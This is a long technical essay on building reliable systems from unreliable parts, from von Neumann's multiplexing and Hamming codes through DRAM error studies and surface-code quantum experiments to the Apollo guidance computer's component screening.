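Von Neumann calculated the bundle sizes by assuming that errors are independent and occur with the same probability, ε, in every gate. He thought it "a good deal more realistic" that malfunctions would depend on the state of the network and on each other, but he chose the simpler assumption for the time being. Near the end of the lectures he also called a constant ε unrealistic. A gate might fail more often with some inputs than with others, its failure rate might change over time or with its surroundings, and different gates would probably have different rates. He did not attempt the much more complicated calculation needed to account for these variations.

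Von Neumann was also unsure how to find a permutation that would keep errors sufficiently independent. In a network with feedback, a pulse can return to the gate that produced it, causing the machine to repeat its errors. He suggested numbering the lines in binary and moving the last digit of each number to the front to get the line's new position. He considered this plausible but did not prove that it would work.

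How an analyst models the permutation affects the results for small bundles. *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study for PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities, covers bundles of 20, 40 and 60 lines. It reports that an earlier analysis picked the gates' inputs at random with replacement, so one line could be used repeatedly while another went unused. In a true permutation, each line appears exactly once. The two models lead to different conclusions about reliability, although the difference shrinks as the bundle grows. Von Neumann's own formulas are also a poor guide to bundles this small, because they are approximations for large bundles.

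### Moore and Shannon's relays

Some parts, such as relays, can be made reliable with much less redundancy. A relay is a switch whose contact opens or closes in response to an electric current. Moore and Shannon (1956) showed in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* how a sufficiently large number of unreliable relays can form a reliable circuit.

A group of four relays illustrates the principle. All four receive the same control signal. Two contacts in series form one path for the current, and the other two form a second path in parallel. If each contact is closed with probability p, independently of the others, the group conducts with probability

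1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴

Suppose a contact is closed 1% of the time when it should be open, and open 1% of the time when it should be closed. The group then conducts 0.02% of the time when it shouldn't, and fails to conduct 0.04% of the time when it should. The series connection protects against contacts that stick closed, and the parallel path against contacts that stay open. Replacing each contact with another group of four uses sixteen relays and brings both failure probabilities below one in a million.

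Von Neumann obtained the same expression, 2p² − p⁴, for a restoring organ made of perfect NAND gates. With real gates, each round of restoring adds new failures at rate ε. The relay group has no output gate, because the arrangement of the contacts does the voting, so its error can fall below ε. In this example, sixteen relays add more than four nines of reliability, while von Neumann's example needs thousands of gates to add one.

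The expressions 2p² − p⁴ and p are equal at p = 0.618, so the four-relay group helps only if the contacts are closed less than 61.8% of the time when they should be open and more than 61.8% of the time when they should be closed. Other arrangements move this point, so a designer can choose one that suits relays that tend to fail in one direction. The calculation assumes perfect wires and contacts that fail independently, and it applies to switches, not to gates that compute a new output signal.

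### How redundancy grows with the size of the circuit

A calculation with ten times as many operations needs one more nine of reliability per operation to be as likely to succeed. In a multiplexed machine, each additional nine takes a fixed number of extra lines per bundle, so bundle size should grow with the logarithm of the number of operations.

Von Neumann argued for this growth but left parts of the argument unproved, including the existence of a good permutation. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, credit Dobrushin and Ortyukov with making it rigorous. According to PRISM, their 1977 work showed that logarithmic redundancy is enough for every logical function and that some functions can't be computed reliably with less. A circuit of n perfect gates thus needs a number of unreliable gates proportional to n log n, a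 large improvement on the 3^μ of the triplication proof.

### The exact limits on noise

Von Neumann's limits of 0.0073 and 0.0107 applied to particular designs, so other designs might have tolerated worse gates. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, proved that there is a limit for all formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one place. The limit on the tolerable failure probability is strictly below ½, the point at which a gate is no better than a coin flip. This holds for any kinds of gate, as long as each has a bounded number of inputs. Formulas that tolerate failures must also be deeper, and therefore slower, than formulas built from perfect gates. Pippenger acknowledged that his proof did not seem to predict the limit's actual value.

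In 1991, Hajek and Weller found in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that the highest tolerable error rate for three-input gates in a formula is exactly 1/6. Von Neumann's repeated voting breaks down at the same rate, so no other choice of three-input gates can do better in a formula.

The difference between 0.0073 and 1/6 comes from the amount of voting between logical steps. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes the scheme of Hajek and Weller, which uses majority gates to restore signals and a different three-input gate, XNAND, to compute. If the inputs are equally noisy, the output of an XNAND gate only has to be right more than half the time, because further rounds of voting can restore it. Von Neumann's proof required a single round of voting to restore the signal.

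For gates with two inputs, the exact limit on the error probability per gate is (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.0886. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved this for formulas made of NAND gates. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, showed that allowing all sixteen possible two-input gates does not raise the limit. He conjectured that it also holds for circuits that reuse intermediate results. The error probability of NAND gates can therefore be about eight times as high as von Neumann's multiplexing allowed.

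In *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, Evans and Schulman measured how noise destroys information in general circuits. A gate that errs with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it, while k inputs can bring in at most k times as much as one. If k(1 − 2ε)² is below 1, information about the original inputs fades with every level of the circuit, regardless of its design. Reliable computation therefore has an upper limit on ε of ½ − 1/(2√k). For three-input gates the limit is 0.21, which *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) compares with 0.17 for majority voting.

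| Result | Setting | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, triplication | Majority gates, one vote per step | 0.0073 |
| Von Neumann, multiplexing | NAND gates | 0.0107 |
| Unger | Formulas, any two-input gates | 0.0886, exact |
| Hajek and Weller | Formulas, any three-input gates | 0.1667, exact |
| Evans and Schulman | All circuits, three-input gates | 0.2113, upper bound |

In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the final output is better than a coin flip by some fixed margin, however large the calculation. At ε = 0.16, just below the limit for three inputs, repeated voting settles at an error of 38%. Each round increases a small advantage over a coin flip by only 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 rounds, and in a formula each round triples the number of gates. Practical designs therefore need components with error rates far below the threshold.

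The limits also assume that each signal has two possible values. Tan and colleagues studied signals with q possible values, assuming that a failing gate is equally likely to output any of the wrong ones. As the number of inputs per gate grows, the tolerable failure probability approaches (q − 1)/q. With ten values and many inputs per gate, a circuit could in principle tolerate gates that fail almost 90% of the time.

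### Unreliable wires

Von Neumann's model assumes that wires never fail. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, objected that the bundles need connections too intricate to fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length. Longer wires are more likely to fail, so a sufficiently large machine would lose the protection the bundles were meant to provide.

Gács instead considered a row of identical simple machines, or cells, each connected only to its nearest neighbors. Under ordinary voting, each cell adopts the majority value among itself and its two neighbors. This corrects a single wrong cell but leaves any longer run of wrong cells in place, and new errors keep adding such runs until the stored information is lost. Toom had found a simple rule that preserves information in two dimensions, in which each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern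 neighbor and its eastern neighbor.

For a single row, Gács constructed a much more complicated system. Cells form blocks that behave like larger cells, these form still larger blocks, and a program continually repairs this organization as well as the data. He proved that the row can carry out arbitrarily large computations reliably if the error rate p is low enough. The extra space and time each grow as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. His proof assumes only that errors strike any k given places together with probability at most p^k, which is weaker than complete independence. This assumption still excludes a common cause that disables many cells at once, unless that cause is extremely rare. The proof also covers only transient errors.

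Storing information can take less redundancy than computing with it. Gács cites a memory that Taylor designed in 1968 using an error-correcting code. The memory holds K bits for a long time with a number of unreliable parts proportional to K, so the redundancy per bit does not have to increase as the memory grows.

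## Error-correcting codes

Taylor's memory can keep its redundancy per bit constant because an error-correcting code shares its extra bits among all the data. In triple modular redundancy, the two extra copies of a bit protect only that bit, whereas each check bit in a code depends on many data bits. A few overlapping checks can locate one wrong bit among dozens. For stored or transmitted data, a code therefore needs far fewer extra bits than copying does to reach the same reliability.

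### Hamming's code and one flipped bit

Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, reported that two Bell Telephone Laboratories computers contained 8,900 relays and had two or three relay failures a day, or about one in every two to three million operations. The machines detected these failures, so they did not produce wrong results. But they ran unattended at night and on weekends, and a detected failure often stopped the calculation. Hamming therefore wanted machines that could correct an error and continue.

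The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. A single flipped bit makes the total odd, which reveals an error but not its position. Hamming's code uses several parity checks on overlapping groups of bits, so the pattern of failed checks gives the error's position.

His (7,4) code has seven bits, four of them data. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and each makes the number of 1s in its own group even:

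- Group 1 contains positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Group 2 contains positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 4 contains positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Each position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it, so position 5 is in groups 4 and 1. The table shows the data 1100 with its check bits, before and after the bit in position 5 flips.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
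| Type | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Sent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Received | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The receiver counts the 1s in each group. Groups 1 and 4 each have one and fail, while group 2 has two and passes. The numbers of the failed groups add up to 5, so the receiver flips position 5 back. The method also works if the flipped bit is a check bit.

Hamming's code cannot correct two flipped bits. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, the parity checks for groups 1 and 2 fail, and the receiver wrongly changes position 3. To prevent this, Hamming added a parity bit covering the whole word. Two flips leave the overall parity even but cause some group checks to fail, so the receiver detects a double error and does not change the word.

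With k checks there are 2ᵏ patterns of passing and failing. For m data bits, the patterns must distinguish an error in any of the m + k positions from no error at all, so

2ᵏ ≥ m + k + 1

Four data bits need three check bits, and 64 need only seven. Doubling the number of data bits adds about one check bit, whereas triplication adds two bits for every data bit.

### Code distance

The distance of a code is the smallest number of positions in which two of its valid words differ. At distance 2, one error can't turn a valid word into another, so the receiver can detect it. At distance 3, a word with one error is still closer to the original than to any other valid word, so the receiver can correct it. At distance 4, the receiver can correct one error and detect two, and at distance 5, it can correct two. Hamming noted that a designer can give up some correction for more detection. A code of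 distance 5 could instead correct one error and detect three, or detect four and correct none.

For odd d, a code of distance d corrects any (d − 1)/2 errors, so decoding can fail only when at least (d + 1)/2 bits are wrong. If bits fail independently with a small probability ε, the probability that a word fails is therefore roughly proportional to ε^((d+1)/2).

Triplication is a code with two valid words, 000 and 111, so its distance is 3, like that of Hamming's seven-bit code. Both correct one error per word, but triplication needs twelve bits to carry four bits of data, where Hamming's code needs seven.

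### The price of nines in a 64-bit word

Computer memory often stores 64 data bits with eight check bits, seven for Hamming's groups and one for overall parity. Engineers call this a SEC-DED code, for single-error correction and double-error detection. If each bit independently has a 10⁻⁶ probability of being wrong, an unprotected 64-bit word fails with probability of about 64 × 10⁻⁶. The coded word fails only if at least two of its 72 bits are wrong. There are 2,556 pairs of bits, and both bits in a given pair are wrong with probability 10⁻¹², so the coded word fails with probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹.

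| Protection | Extra bits | Word failure | Nines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| SEC-DED code | 8 (12.5%) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 |
| Three copies, vote on each bit | 128 (200%) | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 |

Triplication is more reliable because two errors cause a failure only if they hit copies of the same bit. But it uses sixteen times as many extra bits as the code to gain about one more nine of reliability. Moreover, nearly all failures of the coded word are double errors, which the memory detects. A wrong result goes unnoticed only if at least three bits flip, and the probability of that is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

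A longer word needs proportionally fewer check bits but is more likely to contain more than one error. A block of 512 data bits needs 11 check bits, or about 2%. It fails with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, about seven times the combined failure probability of eight separate 64-bit words.

### Shannon's limit

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) proved that every noisy channel has a capacity. At any rate below it, a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired without lowering the rate further. At rates above it, no code can do this. Repeating each bit three times, then five, then seven also reduces errors, but the share of the transmission that carries data falls toward zero.

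For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p, the capacity per transmitted bit is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In Shannon's example, a channel transmits 1,000 bits per second, and each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong. The capacity is 919 bits per second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which ten bits are wrong, and that missing information amounts to 81 bits. Adding about 9% more bits is therefore enough to make the error rate as low as desired. Sending three copies of each bit would add 200% and still leave three errors in every 10,000 bits.

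The figure of 919 comes from counting the possible messages. A block of 1,000 bits usually has about ten errors, which can fall in roughly 2⁸¹ ways. Each valid word therefore needs about 2⁸¹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible received blocks to itself, which leaves room for about 2⁹¹⁹ valid words. Shannon chose the words at random and showed that, below capacity, the average chance of confusing two of them approaches zero as the blocks get longer, so at least one code must do as well as that average.

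At a fixed rate below channel capacity, the chance of a decoding error falls exponentially with block length. Each added nine of reliability therefore requires a longer block but no larger share of check bits. Longer blocks mean longer delays and more decoding work, and Shannon acknowledged that his proof gave no practical way to build a good code. Memory uses short blocks because the processor needs each word immediately, so it needs a larger share of check bits. For a bit-error probability of 10⁻⁶, Shannon's limit is about 0.002% extra bits, but the memory code adds 12.5%.

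Shannon also wrote that redundancy has to suit the structure of the noise. In his artificial example, each block of seven bits has either no error or exactly one, and all eight cases are equally likely. The capacity is 4/7, and Hamming's code reaches it with no errors. The same code would work poorly against noise that flips neighboring bits together.

### What goes wrong in real memory

Errors in computer memory turned out to be clustered. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) analyzed errors in most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. DRAM, a computer's main working memory, comes in modules that each carry many chips. Over 8% of modules had at least one correctable error a year, and the average was nearly 4,000 errors per module per year. Among modules with any errors, the worst 20% accounted for more than 94% of the total. A module that had one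 correctable error was 13 to 228 times as likely to have another that month as an error-free module was to have its first.

A rough calculation shows that the memory errors were far from independent. Some of the servers had a scrubber, a circuit that reads through memory, corrects single-bit errors and writes the words back, typically at one gigabyte every 45 minutes. If 4,000 errors a year struck a one-gigabyte module at random, two would occur in the same word between scrubs about once in 200,000 years. Modules with SEC-DED codes actually had an uncorrectable error about once in 250 to 400 years, at least 500 times as often.

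The 4,000 errors came from fewer than 4,000 separate faults, however. Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues warn in *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (2015) that counting errors instead of faults can lead to wrong conclusions, because a program may read one broken cell thousands of times. Having fewer faults makes the assumption of independence even less plausible, because two independent faults would fall in the same word by chance even more rarely.

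*A Study of DRAM Failures in the Field* (Sridharan and Liberty, 2012) counted the faults in eleven months of records from Jaguar, a supercomputer with about 2.7 million memory chips. At least 70% of the failures came from permanent faults, which scrubbing (periodically rewriting memory with corrected data) can't repair. Almost half affected more than one bit, often a whole row or column of a chip, because many cells share internal circuits.

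Engineers redesigned the codes to handle the failure of a whole chip. One such code, chipkill, groups bits into symbols and corrects a wrong symbol no matter how many of its bits are wrong. Jaguar used eight-bit symbols and arranged its memory so that each chip contributed to only one symbol in any protected word. A completely broken chip therefore produced at most one wrong symbol per word. Reed–Solomon codes, a family of symbol codes, need two check symbols to correct one wrong symbol and four to correct two (Kim, Kim and Erez, 2016, *Memory Resilience Tutorial*). Jaguar had two check chips for every sixteen data chips, the same 12.5% overhead as a SEC-DED word.

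Sridharan and Liberty estimated that chipkill reduced node failures from uncorrected memory errors by a factor of 42 compared with SEC-DED. At Google, machines with chipkill had three to eight times fewer uncorrectable errors per module. Schroeder and colleagues attributed the difference to the code but could not be certain, since the machines also differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues give correction rates of 99.94% for chipkill and 91% for SEC-DED, which means SEC-DED leaves about 150 times as many errors uncorrected. These comparisons measure different things, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but chipkill does better in all three.

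A SEC-DED code can also fail without reporting an error. When one chip corrupts three or more bits of a word, the pattern of failed checks may look like a single error elsewhere, and the memory then changes a correct bit. Sridharan and colleagues found that this code could leave up to 20 undetected errors per chip in a billion hours. In a machine with 2.7 million such chips, that rate would mean up to one undetected error about every 19 hours.

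### Why computation is harder to protect

Memory can check a stored word because it computed the check bits earlier, when the word was correct. A calculation produces a new result that has no check bits yet. If a processor adds 2 and 2, gets 5 and stores the result, the memory computes valid check bits for 5, and every later check passes. To find the mistake, another circuit has to repeat the sum or test the answer in some other way. A language model's answer to a new question has no check bits either, so agents have to rely on repeated attempts and verifiers.

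Hamming recognized that such errors do more damage in a computer than in a telephone exchange. An exchange has many parallel paths, so a fault might cause a few wrong numbers while other calls go through.

A machine could compute directly on coded data, keeping the check bits in place throughout, but this works only for some operations. In Hamming's code, the words for 12 and 5 are 0111100 and 0100101. The XOR operation, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ, produces 0011001, the valid word for the correct result, 9. The AND operation, which gives 1 only where both bits are 1, produces 0100100. Its four data bits correctly represent 4, but all three checks fail. The receiver would flip position 7 and change the right answer to 5, although no component had malfunctioned.

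Some operations on coded data don't preserve the code, so they require a special procedure. The gates that carry out this procedure and those that check and correct the result can also fail, and one bad gate may damage several bits of the same word. Von Neumann's bundles handle these problems by using the simplest code, repetition, but with much more overhead than a memory code.

### Quantum error correction

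Quantum computers have to protect data while computing on it, and their parts are still unreliable enough for researchers to measure the effects of both redundancy and better components. Under quantum mechanics, an unknown qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, cannot be copied. A code therefore cannot store three copies of it and has to spread one logical qubit over many physical ones.

The most widely tested of these codes for superconducting processors, the surface code, arranges data qubits in a square grid of d rows and d columns, where d is the code distance. Additional measure qubits between them repeatedly check the parity of their neighbors without revealing the stored information. An ordinary computer, called the decoder, uses these checks to infer which errors occurred. If p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold, the logical qubit's error rate per cycle of checks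 is approximately

p_L ≈ A(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where A is a constant. The exponent is again the smallest number of errors that can defeat a code of distance d. A designer can reduce p_L by improving the components, which lowers p, or by adding redundancy, which raises d. The surface code uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, including the measure qubits. The table gives p_L as a multiple of A.

| Physical error rate | d = 7 (97 qubits) | d = 11 (241 qubits) | d = 15 (449 qubits) |
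|---|---|---|---|
| p_th | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p_th/2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/256 |
| p_th/4 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 1/65,536 |
| p_th/10 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/100,000,000 |

When the physical error rate is half the threshold and the code distance is 7, halving the physical error rate reduces the logical error rate sixteenfold. Increasing the distance to 15 has the same effect but takes 225 data qubits instead of 49, about 4.6 times as many. Adding redundancy is more effective at a tenth of the threshold, where going from distance 7 to 11 reduces the logical error rate a hundredfold with about 2.5 times the data qubits. Halving the physical error rate at distance 7 still gives a sixteenfold reduction.

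Above the threshold, larger codes fail more often, and the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) calls encoding self-defeating there. The threshold depends on the assumed noise. For the surface code, the guide gives an upper bound of about 10.9% in a simplified model. *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) simulates more realistic gate errors and finds a threshold between 0.5% and 1.14% per gate, which is close to the limit for von Neumann's multiplexing.

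### Google's experiment below the threshold

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024) compared codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a superconducting processor with 105 qubits. The researchers stored a known state, ran up to 250 cycles of checks, and tested whether the decoder recovered it. Each increase of two in distance reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14, which by the formula puts the processor's physical error rate at about half the threshold. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits and had a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle. Its logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

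At that rate the stored information is almost random after 1,000 cycles, or about a millisecond. Many applications need error rates below 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 10 million times lower. The Google team estimated that reaching even 10⁻⁶ by redundancy alone would take a distance-27 code with 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit. Halving the physical error rate would then reduce the logical error rate by another factor of 10,000. By the formula, getting the same reduction from a larger code would take about 5,600 physical qubits per logical qubit.

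The researchers tested the formula by deliberately adding errors. In the surface code, the logical error rate scaled with the physical error rate raised to only about 80% of the predicted exponent. At distance 7, halving physical errors would therefore reduce logical errors by a factor of about 9 instead of 16. The researchers suspected that correlations between errors caused the shortfall. One known source of correlations is leakage, in which a qubit leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1 and disturbs its neighbors. Removing leakage from the data qubits reduced the number of detected errors by only 12% but increased the suppression factor by 35%, so these errors did harm far out of proportion to their number.

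To look for rarer problems, the team used a repetition code, which protects against only one of the two basic types of quantum error but reaches very low error rates with few qubits. At distance 15, halving the rate of detected errors cut logical errors by a factor of 250, close to the 256 (2⁸) that the formula predicts. Beyond distance 15, further redundancy helped less and less, and the logical error rate leveled off at about 10⁻¹⁰.

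Bursts of correlated errors caused this floor. In 5.5 hours of operation, six bursts each disturbed about 30 neighboring qubits at once, and the researchers did not know why. An earlier processor had a different kind of burst about every ten seconds, which kept its error rate near 10⁻⁶. The team credited a change in the design of the qubits' junctions with removing most of those bursts. Those four nines of reliability came from better components, when a larger code could no longer provide them.

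The decoder, like a voter, can also limit the system's reliability. It has to process a new set of checks every 1.1 microseconds, or unprocessed data piles up. On a second processor with a distance-5 code, the error rate was 0.35% per cycle with a decoder fast enough to keep up and 0.27% with a slower one that analyzed the same data afterward. Keeping up is harder with larger codes because the number of checks per cycle grows with the square of the distance.

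### From quantum memory to quantum computation

*A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) cites a second below-threshold surface-code experiment, in which He and colleagues used microwaves to suppress leakage. It also cites a 2025 experiment on a different design, the color code, by Lacroix of the Google team and colleagues. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (October 2026) reported that the logical error per cycle also falls with distance on an IBM processor available through the cloud. Qubit quality varies across the chip and the researchers chose which patches to use, so the result may not hold for the whole processor.

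These results are mostly about memory. Logical operations are more demanding. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports experiments with distance-3 codes and simulations of three basic logical gates at larger distances. In the simulations, the processor's current error rates put the gates in a crossover region around the threshold, where a larger code brings no clear improvement. When physical errors were halved, the error rates of all three gates fell clearly as the distance grew.

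## Making the components better

In Google's quantum experiment, a new junction design removed most error bursts of a kind that a larger code could not correct. Hardware engineers have long improved parts this way, by finding the physical cause of a failure and changing the design or manufacturing process. They also run parts below their rated voltage, current or temperature (derating), operate new parts for a while so that weak ones fail before delivery (burn-in), and test every part and discard the doubtful ones (screening). Using fewer types of part lets them study each type more closely. Sometimes they replace the technology altogether.

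### Vacuum tubes on the seabed

The first transatlantic telephone cable, opened in 1956, needed amplifiers called repeaters along the ocean floor, and these used vacuum tubes. According to *Electron Tubes for the Transatlantic Cable System* (1957), a life of a few thousand hours was good enough for a tube in home entertainment equipment. But lifting the cable to replace a repeater could cost several hundred thousand dollars and interrupt service for a long time, so the engineers wanted tubes that would cause no system failure for perhaps twenty years.

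Wooley (1959) describes a repeater about every 37.5 miles, each with a three-stage tube amplifier and about 60 components. The repeaters were meant to operate for about 20 years without a single component failing. The long section between Scotland and Newfoundland contained 306 tubes. If these had been ordinary tubes that failed at random after an average of 5,000 hours, one would have failed about every 16 hours.

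The engineers changed the design of the tubes, controlled the materials and fabrication, and tested each tube in detail. They ran the finished tubes for about 5,000 hours before choosing which to use in the repeaters. Such a long test makes sense only for a part that wears out very slowly, because it uses up some of the part's life, and an ordinary tube might have had little left.

According to the introduction to an online reprint of Radio & TV News' *20-Year Tubes for Transatlantic Cable* (1957), the cable remained in service until 1978 without a technical failure, although a trawler once snagged it. If this is right, the 306 tubes ran for almost 60 million tube-hours without a failure that mattered. Ordinary tubes would have failed about 12,000 times over the same number of hours.

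### From tubes to integrated circuits

Few systems could justify this much work on every tube. Transistors have no heated cathode to wear out, and an integrated circuit puts several transistors and resistors on one chip, which removes many of the joints between separate parts. The Apollo guidance computer, which helped astronauts navigate to the Moon and back, was an early use of integrated circuits. Its basic circuit was a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 0. Each gate replaced three separate transistors and four separate resistors.

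Hall (1966), who led the computer's hardware design at MIT, reported a rate of 0.030 failures per million hours for its integrated circuits. This figure rests on only about seven failures in 221 million part-hours of operation. A tube with an average life of 5,000 hours fails 200 times per million hours, or almost 7,000 times as often. Replacing tubes with integrated circuits and selecting the new parts carefully together added nearly four nines of reliability.

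The new technology alone would not have made the Apollo circuits this reliable. Hall (1972), in *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*, put the failure rate of standard integrated circuits at 0.1 to 1 per million hours, about 3 to 30 times the rate he reported for the Apollo circuits.

### Two computers for the Moon missions

NASA's Moon missions used both approaches to reliability. The Saturn V rocket's computer had triplicated logic, while each Apollo spacecraft had a guidance computer with a single processor.

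*Application of redundancy in the Saturn 5 guidance and control system* explains that the rocket's guidance and control system was so complex that it would not have been reliable enough without redundancy. The engineers therefore added redundancy at every level, from pairs and groups of four resistors, capacitors or relays up to complete backup subsystems.

The NASA Office of Logic Design's *Redundancy* describes the Saturn rocket's computer. Its designers divided the logic into seven modules, triplicated each one and put voters on the outputs. The memory had two copies, each with parity checks. If the copy in use showed an error, the computer switched to the other and used it to correct both. Other circuits alerted the ground crew whenever a voter's inputs disagreed, so that nobody would launch with a broken copy hidden by the vote. Over 250 hours, the triplicated logic was about twenty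 times as reliable as a single copy, but it used about 3.5 times as many components. The reliability figure must be calculated, because too few Saturn rockets flew for anyone to measure it.

The Apollo computer had to work with a probability of 0.998, which allows one failure in 500 missions. An early estimate of the failure rate was much higher, and would have been only marginally acceptable even if the computer were switched on for just a tenth of the flight. The designers first planned to carry spare modules that astronauts could install, and they studied adding a second computer with a manual switch. They dropped in-flight repair when they had to seal the computer against moisture. According to Hall, no form of redundancy they studied met the limits on power, size and weight.

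NASA's *Computers in Spaceflight* cites a May 1964 memo about a meeting on using the Saturn computer in Apollo. According to estimates from the previous year, a Saturn-type machine would use 300 watts, compared with 100 watts for the Apollo design. It would also weigh about as much as an Apollo computer with a full set of spares. NASA kept the single-processor design. The version that carried astronauts weighed 70 pounds and used 55 watts.

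The single processor was acceptable partly because NASA had moved the redundancy outside the computer. Ground control could guide the command module back to Earth, and the lunar module had a separate, simpler guidance system for aborting a landing. A computer failure could therefore end a mission without killing the crew.

### How the Apollo engineers improved one circuit

One early analysis assumed that each integrated circuit would fail 0.2 times per million hours, which left the computer well short of its reliability target. Hall writes that the mission needed a rate closer to 0.01. The final computer had about 2,800 NOR-gate packages. Over 20 hours, the chance that at least one would fail was 1.1% at the first rate and 0.06% at the second, while the whole computer was allowed a 0.2% chance of failure. The engineers therefore needed about the same twentyfold improvement that triplication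 gave the Saturn logic.

The designers began by limiting the number of part types. Adding other logic circuits, such as a ready-made memory element, would have reduced the number of packages. But the designers estimated that producing and qualifying even a second type would cost more than it saved, and they still thought so afterward. The circuit engineers complained constantly about the restricted choice of parts. But the limit left the reliability group with fewer parts to study, and large orders gave suppliers a reason to meet the group's standards. A power-supply transistor that appeared only once in each computer needed as much analysis as a part used in large numbers.

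The engineers opened samples and inspected their construction to learn how the circuits failed. They then exposed about 100 circuits from each manufacturer to increasing stress, analyzed the failures and asked the manufacturer to correct the causes. Jack Poundstone, an engineer on the program, recalled in the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *AGC Conference 3* (2001) that the policy was to analyze every failure until the team understood it.

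Every circuit for a flight computer went through screening and burn-in. Analysts classified the failures by cause and allowed fewer failures from causes that the tests were worse at detecting. A lot of 5,000 gates could pass one group of tests with 15 failures from weakly attached wires, because spinning the gates in a centrifuge reliably broke such wires. It could have only one failure from corroded or scratched metal tracks, and no unexplained failures. Discarding only the failed parts isn't enough when a test misses some of the flawed ones, because each one it catches suggests that others remain.

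The engineers set the limits so that about 80% of the best supplier's lots would pass. The other 20% had caused trouble in earlier computers. The rule also kept managers from sacrificing quality to meet production schedules. Early in the program, managers had used parts that the reliability group had rejected, and the modules built with them failed and had to be scrapped.

Derating helped with flaws that the tests missed. Some transistors were poorly attached to their cases, so they lost heat too slowly, and testing every transistor for this would have been difficult and expensive. The computer's thermal design left enough margin for these transistors to work anyway.

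A reliable type of part did not always stay reliable. One supplier fixed its weak wire bonds, but the problem returned after the company moved its factory. In the abstract of a 1967 report, Partridge and Hanley linked both field failures and varying screening results to changes at the parts manufacturers. A low failure rate measured last year is therefore weak evidence that this year's parts are reliable, unless someone keeps testing them.

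### The Apollo computer's record

By the end of 1971, 42 computers of the final design had suffered five failures in the field that could have affected a mission. All five occurred on the ground, four of them in NOR gates. From these data, Hall calculated a mean time between failures of 50,000 hours, compared with an early prediction of about 3,000. This implies a 0.4% chance of failure during a 200-hour mission, about twice the original target.

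The result depends heavily on which hours are counted. Dividing the 876,000 hours of total age by five failures gives 175,000 hours. The computers were switched on for only about 44,000 of those hours, which gives about 8,700 hours between failures and a 97.7% chance of surviving the mission. Hall argued that the observed faults, such as corrosion and slowly cracking bonds, developed whether or not the computer was on. He assigned each one to aging, vibration or temperature changes, which produced the figure of 50,000. His argument is plausible, but five failures are too few to test it. If he was right, switching the computer off during quiet parts of the flight would have saved power without preventing many failures.

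| Part | Failures per million hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tube | 200 | Assumed life of 5,000 hours |
| Atlantic cable tube | None reported | Almost 60 million hours |
| Standard integrated circuit | 0.1–1 | Hall's 1972 estimate |
| Apollo integrated circuit, to 1966 | 0.030 | 221 million hours of operation |
| Apollo NOR-gate package, to 1971 | 0.033 | Four failures, counting hours switched on |
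| Apollo NOR-gate package, to 1971 | 0.0016 | The same failures, counting total age |

Better parts didn't protect the computer from every disturbance. During the Apollo 11 landing, unexpected radar signals took up more than 15% of its computing time, and it dropped less important tasks to keep up. Lightning struck Apollo 12 shortly after launch and disturbed the power supply, but the computer restarted successfully. Hall said the restart capability may have saved some missions and concluded that transient failures were more common than permanent ones. The computer therefore used some redundancy, though it repeated work rather than duplicating hardware.

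### Finding rarer faults

Once engineers have removed the common faults, the remaining ones are harder to find. The Apollo computer's erasable memory passed a test that stressed it far beyond normal use, but fine copper wires in later units broke during vibration. The chance of a break was too low to show up in the single unit tested. Hall later thought that testing several units could have exposed the weakness.

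Corrections and tests can also create new faults. After some chips came loose from their packages, the manufacturer began scrubbing chips harder against the base during assembly. This left small piles of gold, and pieces that broke off could cause short circuits. A leak test forced corrosive liquid into packages that leaked badly, and some of these packages then passed the test. In one experiment, engineers repeatedly vibrated 85 good relays to shake out loose particles. After sixteen rounds, only 26 still worked.

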